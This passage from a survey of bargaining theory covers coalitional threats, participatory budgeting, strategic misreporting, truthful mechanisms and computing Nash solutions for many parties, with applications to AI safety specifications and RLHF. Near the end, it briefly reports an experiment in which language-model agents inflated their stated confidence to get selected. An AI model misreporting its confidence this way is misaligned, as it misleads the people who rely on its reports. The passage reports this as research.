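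The two methods also differ when the pair's option is too weak to use. If parties 1 and 2 could secure only 0.6 together, the equal split would already give them more, so the constraint would not affect the outcome. Raising their disagreement payoffs to 0.3 each would still move the outcome to (0.433, 0.433, 0.133).

The main argument for the constraint is that a threat to leave is credible only if the party would gain by leaving. Talamàs (2019), in *Nash bargaining with endogenous outside options*, gives the example of a graduate and an employer who can produce one dollar together and nothing alone. Suppose the graduate could earn 0.3 elsewhere and the employer has no other candidate. Under the constraint, the wage is still 0.5, because the graduate would not give up 0.5 for 0.3. Giving the graduate 0.3 first and splitting the remaining 0.7 equally would raise the wage to 0.65. If the graduate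 could earn 0.6 elsewhere, the employer would have to pay 0.6 under the constraint.

But the principle applies only to options that people choose to take. If an accident could end the talks and leave the parties with their fallback payoffs, those payoffs affect the terms even when nobody would choose them. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on how the talks can fail.

In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, Ray and Vohra (2024) derive the constraint method from six axioms. Four adapt Nash's axioms: Pareto optimality, symmetry when no coalition has a threat, scale invariance, and independence of irrelevant alternatives with the threats held fixed. The fifth is a form of continuity, and the sixth, which they call the expansion axiom, is new.

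Suppose only two outcomes, x and y, are feasible, no coalition blocks either, and the rule allows x. The expansion axiom requires that some set of factors above 1, one for each party, exists such that the rule still allows the enlarged x when each party's payoffs in both outcomes are multiplied by its factor and the threats stay the same. The factors may differ between parties. Without coalitional threats, the axiom follows from scale invariance.

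Enlarging the payoffs is equivalent to keeping them fixed and shrinking the threats, since only the units differ. Ray and Vohra use the axiom repeatedly, together with continuity, to shrink the threats to nothing. So a rule that allows x when there are threats must also allow it when there are none, and the other axioms then require x to have at least as large a Nash product as y. Threats therefore affect the choice only by ruling outcomes out. The only rule with all six properties maximizes the product of the gains over the unblocked outcomes.

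One of Ray and Vohra's examples shows how subtracting threats violates the axiom. The feasible outcomes are (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4), and parties 1 and 2 have a joint threat worth an average of 1 to each. A rule that subtracts these averages and multiplies what remains ranks the two outcomes equally, because 2 × 2 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 4 are both 4. If the payoffs in both outcomes double while the threat stays the same, the products become 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 and 3 × 3 × 8 = 72, so the rule selects (4, 4, 8) and drops (6, 6, 2). Ray and Vohra show that every other expansion has the same effect.

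They consider the axiom weak because it matters only when a rule is exactly indifferent between two outcomes. Yet it excludes every rule under which an unused threat improves a coalition's terms. Someone who thinks such threats confer bargaining power has a reason to reject the axiom.

### Which threats are credible

Under the core, a coalition can threaten to leave and adopt any division of what it could secure on its own. Ray and Vohra object that the members of a departing coalition would have to bargain over that division, under the same rule as everyone else. In the one-pair example, parties 1 and 2 would split their 0.8 equally, so their only credible threat is 0.4 each.

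A coalition leaves only if all its members gain, so the full group can prevent this by giving 0.4 to either party 1 or party 2. The largest product is then at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). Party 3 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2, and parties 1 and 2 get different amounts even though they are identical. A coin toss between these outcomes would not restore equality, because parties 1 and 2 would each expect 0.35 and would both rather leave before the toss.

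The argument depends on what the pair can promise in advance. If party 1 has 0.4 and party 2 has 0.3, party 2 would be willing to leave with party 1 and give it 0.45. Ray and Vohra rule out this deal by assuming that the pair would split equally once alone. If the two could sign a binding contract before leaving, they could block the outcome.

For larger groups, the definition starts with single parties and works upwards, with each coalition's solution becoming its threat against the larger coalitions that contain it. Ray and Vohra prove that when feasible sets are convex, it is enough to consider each coalition's plain Nash solution, even if some of its members would break up that agreement. Whenever they would, their smaller coalition has a credible threat that also blocks the original outcome. With money and equal weights, the plain Nash solution is an equal split, so an outcome survives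 if, in every coalition, at least one member already gets as much as an equal split of the coalition's money would give.

Restricting threats to credible ones can produce an agreement even when the core is empty. In the three-pair example, at least one member of every pair must get 0.4, so two of the three parties must get 0.4. The solutions are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and its rearrangements.

| Approach | Only parties 1 and 2 can secure 0.8 | Every pair can secure 0.8 |
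|---|---|---|
| Plain Nash solution | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333), blocked | (0.333, 0.333, 0.333), blocked |
| Compte and Jehiel | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | None, since the core is empty |
| Disagreement payoffs of 0.4 for each threatening party | (0.467, 0.467, 0.067) | None, since the payoffs add up to 1.2 |
| Ray and Vohra, credible threats | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) in any order |

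Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, prove that when parties can transfer money, a solution exists and wastes nothing if the full group can produce at least as much as the total from any separate groups it could split into. They construct the solution by giving each member of the coalition with the highest average payoff that average, then repeating the step with the remaining parties until none are left. No coalition can block the result with an equal split, because a coalition with a higher average would have been chosen earlier. The condition as published is too weak because it compares the full group only with pairs of separate groups. If three parties can each secure 0.5 alone and the full group has only 1, the condition can hold although no division gives each party at least 0.5.

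A solution may exist but be unfair when the population is large. Suppose 1,000,001 people divide a sum of money and any majority could take all of it. The core is empty, because the people outside any winning majority can always tempt some of its members away. The smallest majority has 500,001 members, who would each get 1/500,001 of the money if they split it equally. To leave no majority whose members would all gain from an equal split, the full group must give at least that much to 500,001 people, which uses up all the money and leaves the other 500,000 with nothing.

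### What negotiators would do

Economists have also modelled the talks as a sequence of offers, to find out whether self-interested parties would reach these outcomes. In Compte and Jehiel's model, a randomly chosen party in each period proposes a team and a division of the team's surplus. Only one team may form, the full team produces the most, and parties value a payoff less the later they receive it. As the parties become more patient, any efficient equilibrium in which behaviour does not depend on past offers approaches the core outcome with the largest product of payoffs. Such an equilibrium may not exist, even if the core is non-empty.

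*A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, by Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993), shows that parties can delay agreement or settle for a smaller coalition even though the full group would produce more. In their model, the first party to reject an offer makes the next one. In the three-pair example, if the parties are very patient, anyone who receives an offer can expect about 0.4 from rejecting it and proposing a pair. A proposer who forms a pair therefore gives one partner 0.4 and keeps 0.4. Including the third party would add only 0.2 to the total but require giving away another 0.4. The proposer therefore forms a pair, the third party gets nothing, and the total is 0.2 less than the full group would produce.

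Lee (2013), in *Bargaining and Buyout*, finds that letting parties buy each other's resources and rights in advance often fails to prevent the loss, because no efficient equilibrium of this kind exists. The result holds, under a condition on the parties' patience, whenever some smaller coalition can produce something and some party adds to what the full group can produce.

The details of the procedure can change the division as well as the total. In a model by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, which Rogna describes in *Coalition Formation and Bargaining Protocols*, a proposer whose offer is rejected may be excluded from the talks. The equilibrium gives each party its Shapley value, which is its average contribution when the parties join in random order. In the one-pair example, party 3 contributes 0.2 if it joins last and nothing otherwise, so it gets 0.067 and the others get 0.467 each,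 the same as when 0.4 is the disagreement payoff. The pair's option to act alone improves its terms here because party 3 could be excluded after a rejected offer.

In the model of Chatterjee and colleagues, many divisions can be equilibria if the parties' behaviour can depend on past offers. Any division that gives each party at least what it could get alone will qualify, provided the parties are patient enough and merging coalitions never reduces what they can produce. For Hart and Mas-Colell's model, by contrast, Rogna reports that Krishna and Serrano proved the Shapley value is still the only equilibrium division if a rejected proposer's chance of staying in the talks is below 1/(n − 1), which is one half for three parties.

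Talamàs obtains a unique prediction by studying a market instead of a fixed group. People of each type keep arriving, so everyone can always find another partner. In one example, a chef produces 100 with a maître and 80 with a manager, while a cook produces 60 with a maître and 50 with a manager. Chefs and maîtres split their 100 equally. A manager who wants to work with a chef must offer the 50 that the chef could get with a maître, which leaves the manager with 30. A cook who wants to work with a manager must offer that same 30, which leaves the cook with 20 of the 50 they produce together.

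Changes spread in one direction through this market. If chefs and maîtres produced 104 together, each would get 52, managers' payoff would fall to 28 and cooks' would rise to 22. But if cooks and managers produced 52, only the cooks would gain. Uniqueness depends on the sharing rule, and Talamàs notes that it can fail if coalitions use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

This result assumes that new parties keep arriving, which limits where it applies. In a market version of the three-pair example, everyone would form pairs and get 0.4, and anyone left over would soon find a partner among the new arrivals. Parties to a treaty cannot rely on new arrivals. If two of three neighbouring states sign without the third, no new neighbour will appear for the third to sign with.

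### When a departure affects those who stay

So far, a coalition could secure the same amount whatever the others did after it left. Vohra and Ray also study agreements that affect outsiders, such as a pollution treaty between three countries. Each country pays for its own reductions, at a rising cost, and all three benefit equally from the total.

If the countries are identical, full cooperation is worth 3.464 to each in the model's units. If one leaves, the other two get 2.886 each if they keep cooperating and 2.667 each if they stop, so they keep cooperating. The country that left benefits from their reductions and gets 3.495. Each of the three would therefore need 3.495 to stay, and full cooperation does not produce enough to give each of them that much. A country that leaves gains only 0.031, while the other two lose about 1.16 in total.

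The opposite happens in their example of a cartel of three identical firms. In suitable units, each firm earns 12 in the cartel. If one firm left and the other two stayed together, it would earn 16 and they would earn 8 each. But those two would earn 9 each by competing separately, so they would split up, and the firm that left would also earn 9. The cartel survives because a single departure would end all cooperation, whereas leaving the treaty is attractive because the remaining countries are willing to carry on.

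### Shared budgets

The Nash solution does much better when a coalition's entitlement is proportional to its size. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) studies participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget on public projects. The paper assumes that a group of k out of n residents is entitled to k/n of the budget. An allocation is in the core if no group could spend its share in a way that makes all its members better off.

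Fain and colleagues prove that maximizing the product of the residents' utilities gives a core allocation if each resident's utility is proportional to the amounts spent, so that doubling all spending doubles each utility. Their proof uses a market equilibrium with personal prices, but the percentage test for the Nash solution gives a shorter one.

Let x be the Nash allocation, and let y be any way for a group of k residents to spend k/n of the budget. Multiplying all the spending in y by n/k uses the whole budget and multiplies everyone's utility by n/k. By the percentage test, the ratios of these scaled utilities to the utilities under x sum to at most n over all residents. Dividing by n/k, the ratios for y sum to at most k. The k members of the group therefore cannot all have a ratio above 1, so they cannot all prefer y. If residents have unequal bargaining weights, the same proof works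 when a group can spend a share of the budget equal to its share of the total weight.

Suppose half the residents get a utility of 0.6 if the whole budget goes to a library, and the other half get 0.6 if it goes to a sports hall. Everyone gets 0.4 if it goes to a park. If each group spent its half of the budget on its favourite project, everyone would get 0.3. Under the Nash solution, the whole budget goes to the park, and neither group can do better with its half of the money.

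This is consistent with the examples in which a coalition blocks the Nash solution. Parties 1 and 2 are two thirds of the parties but could secure 80% of the total. If they could secure no more than two thirds, the equal split would be in the core. More generally, when n parties divide a fixed sum, a coalition of k blocks the equal split exactly when it could secure more than k/n of the sum. The budgeting rule excludes such coalitions by setting what each group may claim. Its core is therefore a standard of fairness for groups, not a prediction of whether a group with more power than its share of the parties would accept the result.

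The standard also assumes that a departing group loses the benefit of everyone else's spending. This assumption is reasonable for a test of fairness, but a real group that left could still use the park. As in the pollution treaty, the group might do better by leaving even if the agreement is in the core.

Whether the Nash solution is in the core also depends on how utility varies with spending. Suppose two equal groups want different projects, and one group's utility is proportional to spending while the other's is the fourth root of spending. The Nash solution gives the first project 80% of the budget and the second 20%. The second group would do better by spending its half of the budget on its own project, so the allocation is not in the core. Fain and colleagues give another method that finds a core allocation for many utility functions with diminishing returns.

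The Nash solution avoids this failure if a coalition is entitled to a chance to decide instead of a sum of money. Suppose a coalition of k of the n parties may choose any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than under disagreement. Its choice takes effect with probability k/n, and otherwise there is no agreement. Expected gains are proportional to that probability, so the proof works for every convex bargaining problem. For a single party, this is the earlier guarantee of at least 1/n of its largest possible gain. In the fourth-root example, an even chance of controlling the whole budget is worth 0.5 to the second group, and the Nash solution is worth about 0.67.

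Fain and colleagues also computed near-exact core allocations for seven real budget votes, with 200 to 3,000 voters each. They measured each voter's utility by counting the funded projects that the voter had approved, with partial credit for partly funded ones. In Boston, more than 2,000 people voted on how to spend $1 million on ten projects. After rounding to whole projects, the core allocation funded the same projects as a rule that maximizes total utility, and the two methods agreed in almost all the other votes. Fain and colleagues suggest that this may be because voters' preferences were roughly independent. The agreement would probably disappear in a city with a large minority whose preferences differed sharply from the majority's.

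Projects that a city must either build or reject cause more serious problems, because the core can be empty. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (2020) gives an example with six voters and six equally expensive projects, of which the city can afford three. Such a case arises if the voters form two groups of three, each interested in three projects of its own. Within each group, one voter ranks the projects A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Since the city builds only three projects, one group gets at most one. Whichever project that is, two of the group's members prefer the same other project. Those two are a third of the voters and so are entitled to a third of the budget, which is enough to pay for the project they prefer, so no selection is in the core.

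Later work therefore looks for outcomes that are close to the core. *Fair Multiwinner Elections with Allocation Constraints* (2023) proves that maximizing an objective closely related to the Nash product gives an approximate form of the core for a wide range of utility functions, even with further restrictions on which projects can be chosen together. *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) cites a guarantee in absolute units for some kinds of restrictions. *A Tight Bound on the Approximate Core for Participatory Budgeting with Three Agents* (Langevin and Vishnu V., 2026) studies how close an outcome can come to the core with only three voters.

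## Incentives to misreport

To apply a bargaining rule, an arbitrator needs to know each party's fallback and utilities, and usually has to ask the parties for them. A party that understands the rule can often get more by answering falsely, and the rule determines which false answers help.

Suppose three parties divide one unit of a good and only party 1 lies. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each party gets a utility of 0 if they fail to agree, each party's utility equals its share, and each could use the whole unit. The table shows party 1's share first if it is honest and then if it lies.

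| Party 1's lie | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a fallback of 0.1 instead of 0 | 0.333 → 0.4 | 0.333 → 0.4 | 0.333 → 0.4 |
| Claims it could use the whole unit, when it could use only half | No change | 0.2 → 0.333 | No change |
| Claims a utility of x from a share x, when everyone's is √x | 0.333 → 0.5 | 0.333 → 0.5 | 0.333 → 0.5 |
| Reports half its true utility | No change | No change | 0.333 → 0.5 |

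Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party gains nothing by lying about the units of its utility, because both solutions are scale invariant. Exaggerating its largest possible gain helps a party only under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With n parties, the lie in the second row multiplies party 1's share by 2 − 1/n, so the share almost doubles when n is large.

### Attitudes to risk

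The third lie concerns risk aversion, which is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the candidate country's utility from a tariff t is √t, so a sure tariff of 1/4 is as good for it as an even chance of 0 or 1. The Nash solution sets the tariff at 1/3, but would set it at 1/2 if the candidate were risk-neutral, with a utility of t. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, risk aversion lowers the tariff from 1/2 to 0.38.

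Yakar Kannai (1977) and Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler (1981) showed that the Nash solution generally favours the less risk-averse party. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion* (Driesen, Perea and Peters, 2009) notes that the 1981 paper found much the same for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

A party can gain by understating its risk aversion because the Nash solution depends on percentage changes in utility. Raising a party's share by 1% raises its utility by 1% if the party is risk-neutral, but only by about 0.5% if its utility is the square root of its share. If each party's utility is its share raised to some power, the Nash solution divides the good in proportion to those powers, so the powers act as bargaining weights. Among n parties with square-root utilities, one that claims to be risk-neutral gets 2/(n + 1) instead of 1/n. That is a third more with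 two parties and almost twice as much with a million.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied bargaining in which both parties can misreport their utility functions. According to Kıbrıs's summary, each party does best to report the least risk-averse utility function that fits its known preferences, whatever the other party reports. If they are dividing a single good, both claim to be risk-neutral and each gets half. The outcome is still efficient, because every division of the good is efficient, and a more risk-averse party no longer gets a smaller share.

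With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they prefer. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considers two parties who each report a utility function to an arbitrator. He compares this reporting game with a competitive market in which the parties have equal incomes and buy the goods. For a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, Sobel shows that the market outcome for their true preferences, with some technical constraints, is also an equilibrium outcome of the game. Kıbrıs (2002) proved a similar result for any number of parties and for public as well as private goods.

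If parties misreport so skilfully that each report is the best response to all the others, the choice of bargaining rule may matter less than its axioms suggest. But a million people who know little about one another's preferences are unlikely to reach such an equilibrium.

### False fallbacks

Lies about fallbacks are more damaging. Suppose n parties divide one unit, everyone's true fallback is 0, and one party claims a fallback of δ. The Nash solution gives that party δ and then divides the remaining 1 − δ equally, so the liar gets

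δ + (1 − δ)/n.

An honest report would have given the party 1/n, so it gains δ(1 − 1/n) by lying. This gain is half of δ with two parties and 99.9999% of δ with a million. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same result here.

The gain from lying grows with n because the liar bears only 1/n of the loss its claim causes. In a population of a million, a party that claims 0.01 gets about 10,000 times its honest share. Everyone else loses 1% of theirs, so no single victim has much reason to investigate.

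If every party overstates its fallback by the same small amount, the false claims cancel out and each party still gets 1/n. But if a hundred out of a million parties each claim a fallback of 0.01, they take the whole unit and the other 999,900 get nothing. If one more party claims 0.01, no agreement can satisfy everyone. Agreement is also impossible if all n parties claim more than 1/n, and they all end up with their true fallback of 0.

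The rule does nothing to stop this escalation early. If the other parties' claims add up to D, with D below 1, a party does best to claim the remaining 1 − D. Any set of claims that adds up to exactly 1 is therefore an equilibrium. A breakdown is also an equilibrium if the claims are so large that no party could restore agreement by lowering only its own.

Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, proposes a model in which each party chooses how tough to be. Greater toughness always increases the risk that the talks break down, so parties have a reason for restraint. The only equilibrium gives each of the n parties an equal share.

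Agreement can be unlikely even when the shares are equal. Suppose the talks in the fallback example succeed with probability 1 − D, where D is now the total of all the claims. When everyone claims the same amount, a party that raises its claim slightly gains at a rate of (1 − D)(1 − 1/n) from better terms and loses at a rate of 1/n from the greater risk of failure. The gain and loss are equal when the probability of success is 1/(n − 1). Two parties therefore make no false claims, three have an even chance of agreement, and a million almost always fail to agree.

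An arbitrator can sometimes design a rule that leads parties to report their fallbacks honestly. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) constructs an efficient rule for two parties under which neither gains by lying about whether its fallback is strong or weak. An arbitrator can also choose the disagreement point, as Dalrymple does with the random dictator policy. Parties then cannot invent outside offers, but they can still lie about how much they would value each possible dictator's decision.

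### Private and public goods

In markets for private goods, large numbers have the opposite effect. *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem* cites 1976 work by John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite for the conclusion that misreporting becomes less severe as the number of participants grows. Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish later introduced the term "strategy-proof in the large" for rules under which honest reporting becomes approximately optimal in large markets.

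The Nash solution can behave like such a market when parties can lie only about which goods they like. Suppose party 1 values goods A and B at 1 each, and the other n − 1 parties want only A. If party 1 is honest, it gets all of B and none of A. If it pretends that B is almost worthless to it, it gets about 1/n of A and still gets all of B, because nobody else wants B. It therefore gains about 1/n by lying, which shrinks toward zero as the number of parties grows.

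In the equivalent market, where everyone has the same budget, party 1 would spend its whole budget on B if it reported honestly. Its lie makes B almost free, so it can spend the money on A instead. But its budget is only one of n competing for A, so it buys very little of A.

Public goods are different because everyone consumes the same amount. *The incentives for correct revelation of preferences and the number of consumers* (Roberts, 1976) shows that, in this case, the incentive to misreport need not weaken as the number of consumers grows.

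Suppose each of n residents gets a benefit of 2√q from q units of street lighting, and each unit costs n. The city provides the amount that would be efficient if the residents' reports were true, and charges each resident a price per unit equal to the value they report for the last unit. If everyone is honest, the city provides one unit, and each resident pays 1 and has a net benefit of 1. If one resident claims not to value lighting while the others are honest, that resident pays nothing and has a net benefit of 2(n − 1)/n. With a million residents, this lie almost doubles the liar's net benefit. With two residents, it leaves the liar's net benefit unchanged, and even the best partial lie raises it by only 12.5%.

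Having many parties therefore discourages lying when a party's terms depend mainly on other people's reports, as market prices do, but not when its own report directly determines what it pays or receives. The right to refuse also affects the incentive to lie. A trader who demands too much can only withdraw, and the others carry on trading. In a bargain that needs unanimous consent, the others must meet a false claim or lose the whole agreement. If they could divide the full unit without the liar, they would exclude it instead of giving it δ.

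A safety specification combines the two harder conditions, because the same rules apply to everyone and, in the standard theory, every party must consent. One possible remedy is payments that make honest reporting each person's best choice, whatever others report. *Partial equilibrium approach to the free rider problem* considers returning the money raised to the participants in equal shares. Honesty is then no longer always optimal, but the best reports approach the truth as the population grows. If people's willingness to pay is symmetrically distributed, the mechanism makes the efficient decision with a probability as close to 1 as desired. Such payments require a common currency for expressing people's interests, which may not exist for the risks a specification covers.

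### Discarding goods to keep reports honest

*Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) proves that, without payments, a party can gain by lying under the Nash solution even when all parties value each item at either 0 or 1.

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, remove the incentive to lie by giving each party only part of its Nash share. Their partial allocation mechanism applies to divisible goods when doubling a party's bundle doubles its value. It has three steps:

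1. Compute the Nash solution from the reported values.
2. For each party, compute what the Nash solution would have been without that party.
3. Multiply together the other parties' values in step 1, and divide by the product of their values in step 2. The party keeps this fraction of everything it received in step 1, and the mechanism discards the rest.

The fraction a party keeps is smaller when its presence reduces the others' utilities more. In the two-party example with goods A and B, the Nash solution gives B to party 1 and A to party 2. Party 1 keeps all of B because party 2 would get A with or without party 1. Party 2 keeps only half of A because, without party 2, party 1 would get both goods and have utility 2 instead of 1.

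If party 1 now pretends not to want B, the Nash solution gives it half of A and all of B, which is worth 1.5 to it. But party 2's value has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so party 1 keeps only half of its bundle. It ends up with 0.75, when it would have received 1 by reporting honestly.

Honesty is always best for a party. Its payoff is its true value for its Nash share times the fraction of that share it keeps. This equals its true value times the product of everyone else's reported values, divided by a number the party cannot influence. Since the Nash solution maximizes the product of all reported values, an honest report makes it maximize the party's payoff.

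The percentage test for the Nash solution limits how much a party can lose. Removing a party lowers its own value by 100%, so the other parties' percentage increases add up to at most 100%. With n parties, the product of the others' values grows most when their increases are equal, and it is then multiplied by (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n − 1). This factor is 2 for two parties and approaches e, about 2.718, as n grows. Every party therefore keeps at least 1/e of its Nash value. Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee every party more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its Nash value.

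| Parties | Guaranteed by partial allocation | Upper limit for any truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 38.7% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 50% |

The mechanism is most wasteful when everyone wants the same thing. If a million people divide one good, it discards about 63% of it, even though nobody could have gained by misreporting its value. *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) uses machine learning to design mechanisms that waste less. These achieve a higher Nash product but leave people some incentive to lie.

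A second mechanism by Cole and colleagues works much better when many people compete for relatively few goods. If a party's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the parts, the mechanism is truthful and guarantees each party at least a certain fraction of its Nash value. Suppose everyone has a budget of 1, and divide each good's price in the resulting market by that price rounded up to a whole number. The guaranteed fraction is the smallest of these ratios, which is more than 99% if every price is at least 100. Cole and colleagues give the example of Czechoslovakia in the early 1990s, when citizens used vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 state firms.

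Neither mechanism carries over easily to a safety specification. In both, the parties report only how much they value goods, so they could still lie about what they would get without an agreement, as described earlier. The partial allocation mechanism also works by withholding part of a party's share, but nobody can withhold part of a shared rule from one person without changing it for everyone.

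### Giving utility away in advance

Parties can also influence the result openly. *The n-person Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution under pre-donations* (Akin, Platt and Sertel, 2010) studies parties who, before the arbitrator applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, commit to giving away a fraction of whatever they receive.

Suppose three parties value a divisible good at 2, 5 and 12. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them a third of the good, so their gains are about 0.67, 1.67 and 4. If party 3 promises 5/12 of its gain to party 2, and party 2 promises 2/5 of its total gain to party 1, the solution gives the whole good to party 3. Party 3 passes 5 to party 2, which passes 2 to party 1, and their final gains are 2, 3 and 7. All three do better because the party that values the good most gets all of it and compensates the others.

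Akin and colleagues prove that such a chain of donations is an equilibrium for n parties if each values the good at least twice as much as the party below it. This condition becomes implausible as n grows. With 31 parties, the highest value would have to be more than a billion times the lowest.

Making no donations is also an equilibrium if no party values the good more than n times as much as the party below it does, as in the three-party example. This condition is easier to meet in a larger population. The model allows donations only to the next party down. If parties could donate to anyone below them, Akin and colleagues expect that many would leave the giving to others, since a donation to the lowest party benefits everyone.

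Pre-donations make one kind of manipulation benefit everyone, though mainly in small groups whose members have very different values. They do not make parties report their values more honestly, because the model assumes that everyone's values are already known.

### Strategic feedback to language models

People who judge a language model's answers may want to influence how it behaves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that ordinary training implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, which can reward false judgments. For example, a judge who likes answer A best and B second can help A by ranking B last.

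*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a judge can gain by lying under several existing training methods, including *MaxMin-RLHF*. In one example, two judges each care about a different feature of an answer. Answer a has 0.5 of each feature, while answer b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both judges are honest, a method that maximizes the sum of their utilities chooses a. If the first judge pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other judge likes it, their reports about that feature cancel out and the method chooses b. The first judge's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

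In the worst case, a single strategic judge can make one of these methods almost worthless to the group. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with n judges, a method that never rewards lying can guarantee at most 1/n of the best possible total utility. Their proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed judge or choose between two fixed options. The worst case arises when that judge disagrees with everyone else or when both options are nearly worthless, so typical losses could be much smaller.

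Their proposed method estimates how much each judge values each feature and uses the median estimate. Someone already above the median cannot raise it by exaggerating. With d features and m answers from each judge, the possible profit from lying is of order √(d/m), provided the questions are varied enough. The total shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

√(d/n) + n√(d/m).

More judges reduce the first term but increase the second. With 100 times as many judges, each would have to answer 10,000 times as many questions to keep the second term constant. The guarantees also assume that the model can adjust every feature independently, which excludes many of the trade-offs that make bargaining necessary.

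*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods under which no one can gain by lying when utilities are linear in known features. Under any such method, each person in effect gets their favourite option from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. One such method holds a separate vote on every question the model will face. Exaggerating doesn't help because only the direction of each vote counts, but for the same reason a minority's strong preferences count no more than a majority's weak ones.

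Random dictatorship also gives people no reason to lie if it decides the outcome, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can reproduce its expected effects. But people could gain by lying if random dictatorship were only the disagreement point and an arbitrator used the same reports to calculate a Nash solution.

Later checks can keep people honest about facts. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) propose a mechanism for workers who report on matters such as traffic congestion, giving more weight to those whose reports later prove accurate. Hao and Duan prove that the mechanism makes honest reporting optimal, and that over T rounds the total loss compared with relying on the most accurate worker grows only in proportion to √T. Taking the median report can produce a loss proportional to T. However, reports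 of how much someone values privacy or safety can't be checked against later observations in this way.

For subjective answers, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to payment schemes that compare people's reports with one another. These can motivate someone who cares mainly about the payment to report honestly, but a judge who wants to change the model's behaviour may be willing to misreport and lose the money.

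AI systems reporting for a party could respond to the same incentives. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents reported their confidence in answers that the researchers had already fixed. When higher confidence made selection more likely, the agents raised their reports by an average of 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 95.8% of those eligible crossed the cutoff. A scoring rule that rewarded accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. In a separate test where the agents could calculate their payoffs, two mechanisms that added compensation reduced the distortion much further.

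## Computing the outcome for very many parties

Even if every party reports honestly, the outcome can be hard to compute. The difficulty depends on the rule and on whether the parties can divide or mix the options. With divisible goods or lotteries, a computer can find the Nash solution for millions of parties in minutes. If every choice is all or nothing, even getting close to the maximum Nash product can be infeasible.

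### One program or a million

A convex program is an optimization problem in which, if no small feasible change improves an outcome, no large one does either. The Nash solution can be found by solving one such program, maximizing log g₁ + … + log gₙ over the feasible set, where gᵢ is party i's gain. The egalitarian solution can also be found with a single program, which maximizes a number e while keeping every party's gain at e or above.

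To compute the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the arbitrator first finds the ideal point, which gives the largest gain each party could get without leaving anyone else below disagreement. This means solving n separate optimization problems, one for each party. One more problem then finds the largest fraction of these gains that all parties can receive at once. The fairness method of Han and colleagues has a similar first stage, which finds how well a model could serve each group on its own.

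Computing the leximin solution requires solving one optimization program for each round of raising the remaining parties' gains. The lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also requires one program per round, after the ideal point has been computed.

| Rule | Programs for n parties | Programs for a million parties |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1 | 1 |
| Egalitarian | 1 | 1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | n + 1 | 1,000,001 |
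| Leximin | up to n | up to 1,000,000 |
| Lexicographic Kalai–Smorodinsky | up to 2n | up to 2,000,000 |

If each program takes a second, a million programs take about 12 days on one computer. A thousand computers could find the ideal point in about 17 minutes, because each party's largest gain can be calculated separately. Leximin's rounds have to run in order, so extra computers help only within each round. In practice, leximin may need far fewer than n rounds, since many parties can reach their limits in the same round.

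When parties divide goods that they all want more of, and disagreement gives them nothing, the ideal point is easy to compute because each party's largest possible gain is its value for all the goods. This shortcut isn't available when the parties are choosing a shared rule.

The size of each program depends on the number of options as well as on n. Suppose a million people choose among 100 options and lotteries over them. The Nash program has only 100 unknowns, the probabilities of the options. Each check of a proposed lottery requires reading 100 million utilities, which current hardware can do easily.

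### Dividing goods among ten million buyers

The largest reported calculations concern markets. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published the convex program that now bears their names. It divides m goods among n parties, where party i values the whole of good j at vᵢⱼ and receives a share xᵢⱼ of it. The program maximizes

w₁ log(v₁₁x₁₁ + … + v₁ₘx₁ₘ) + … + wₙ log(vₙ₁xₙ₁ + … + vₙₘxₙₘ),

where no share is negative and the shares of each good add up to 1. With equal weights this is the Nash solution, measured from a disagreement point at which everyone gets nothing. The weights also act as budgets, because the program's solution is the outcome of a market in which party i has wᵢ to spend.

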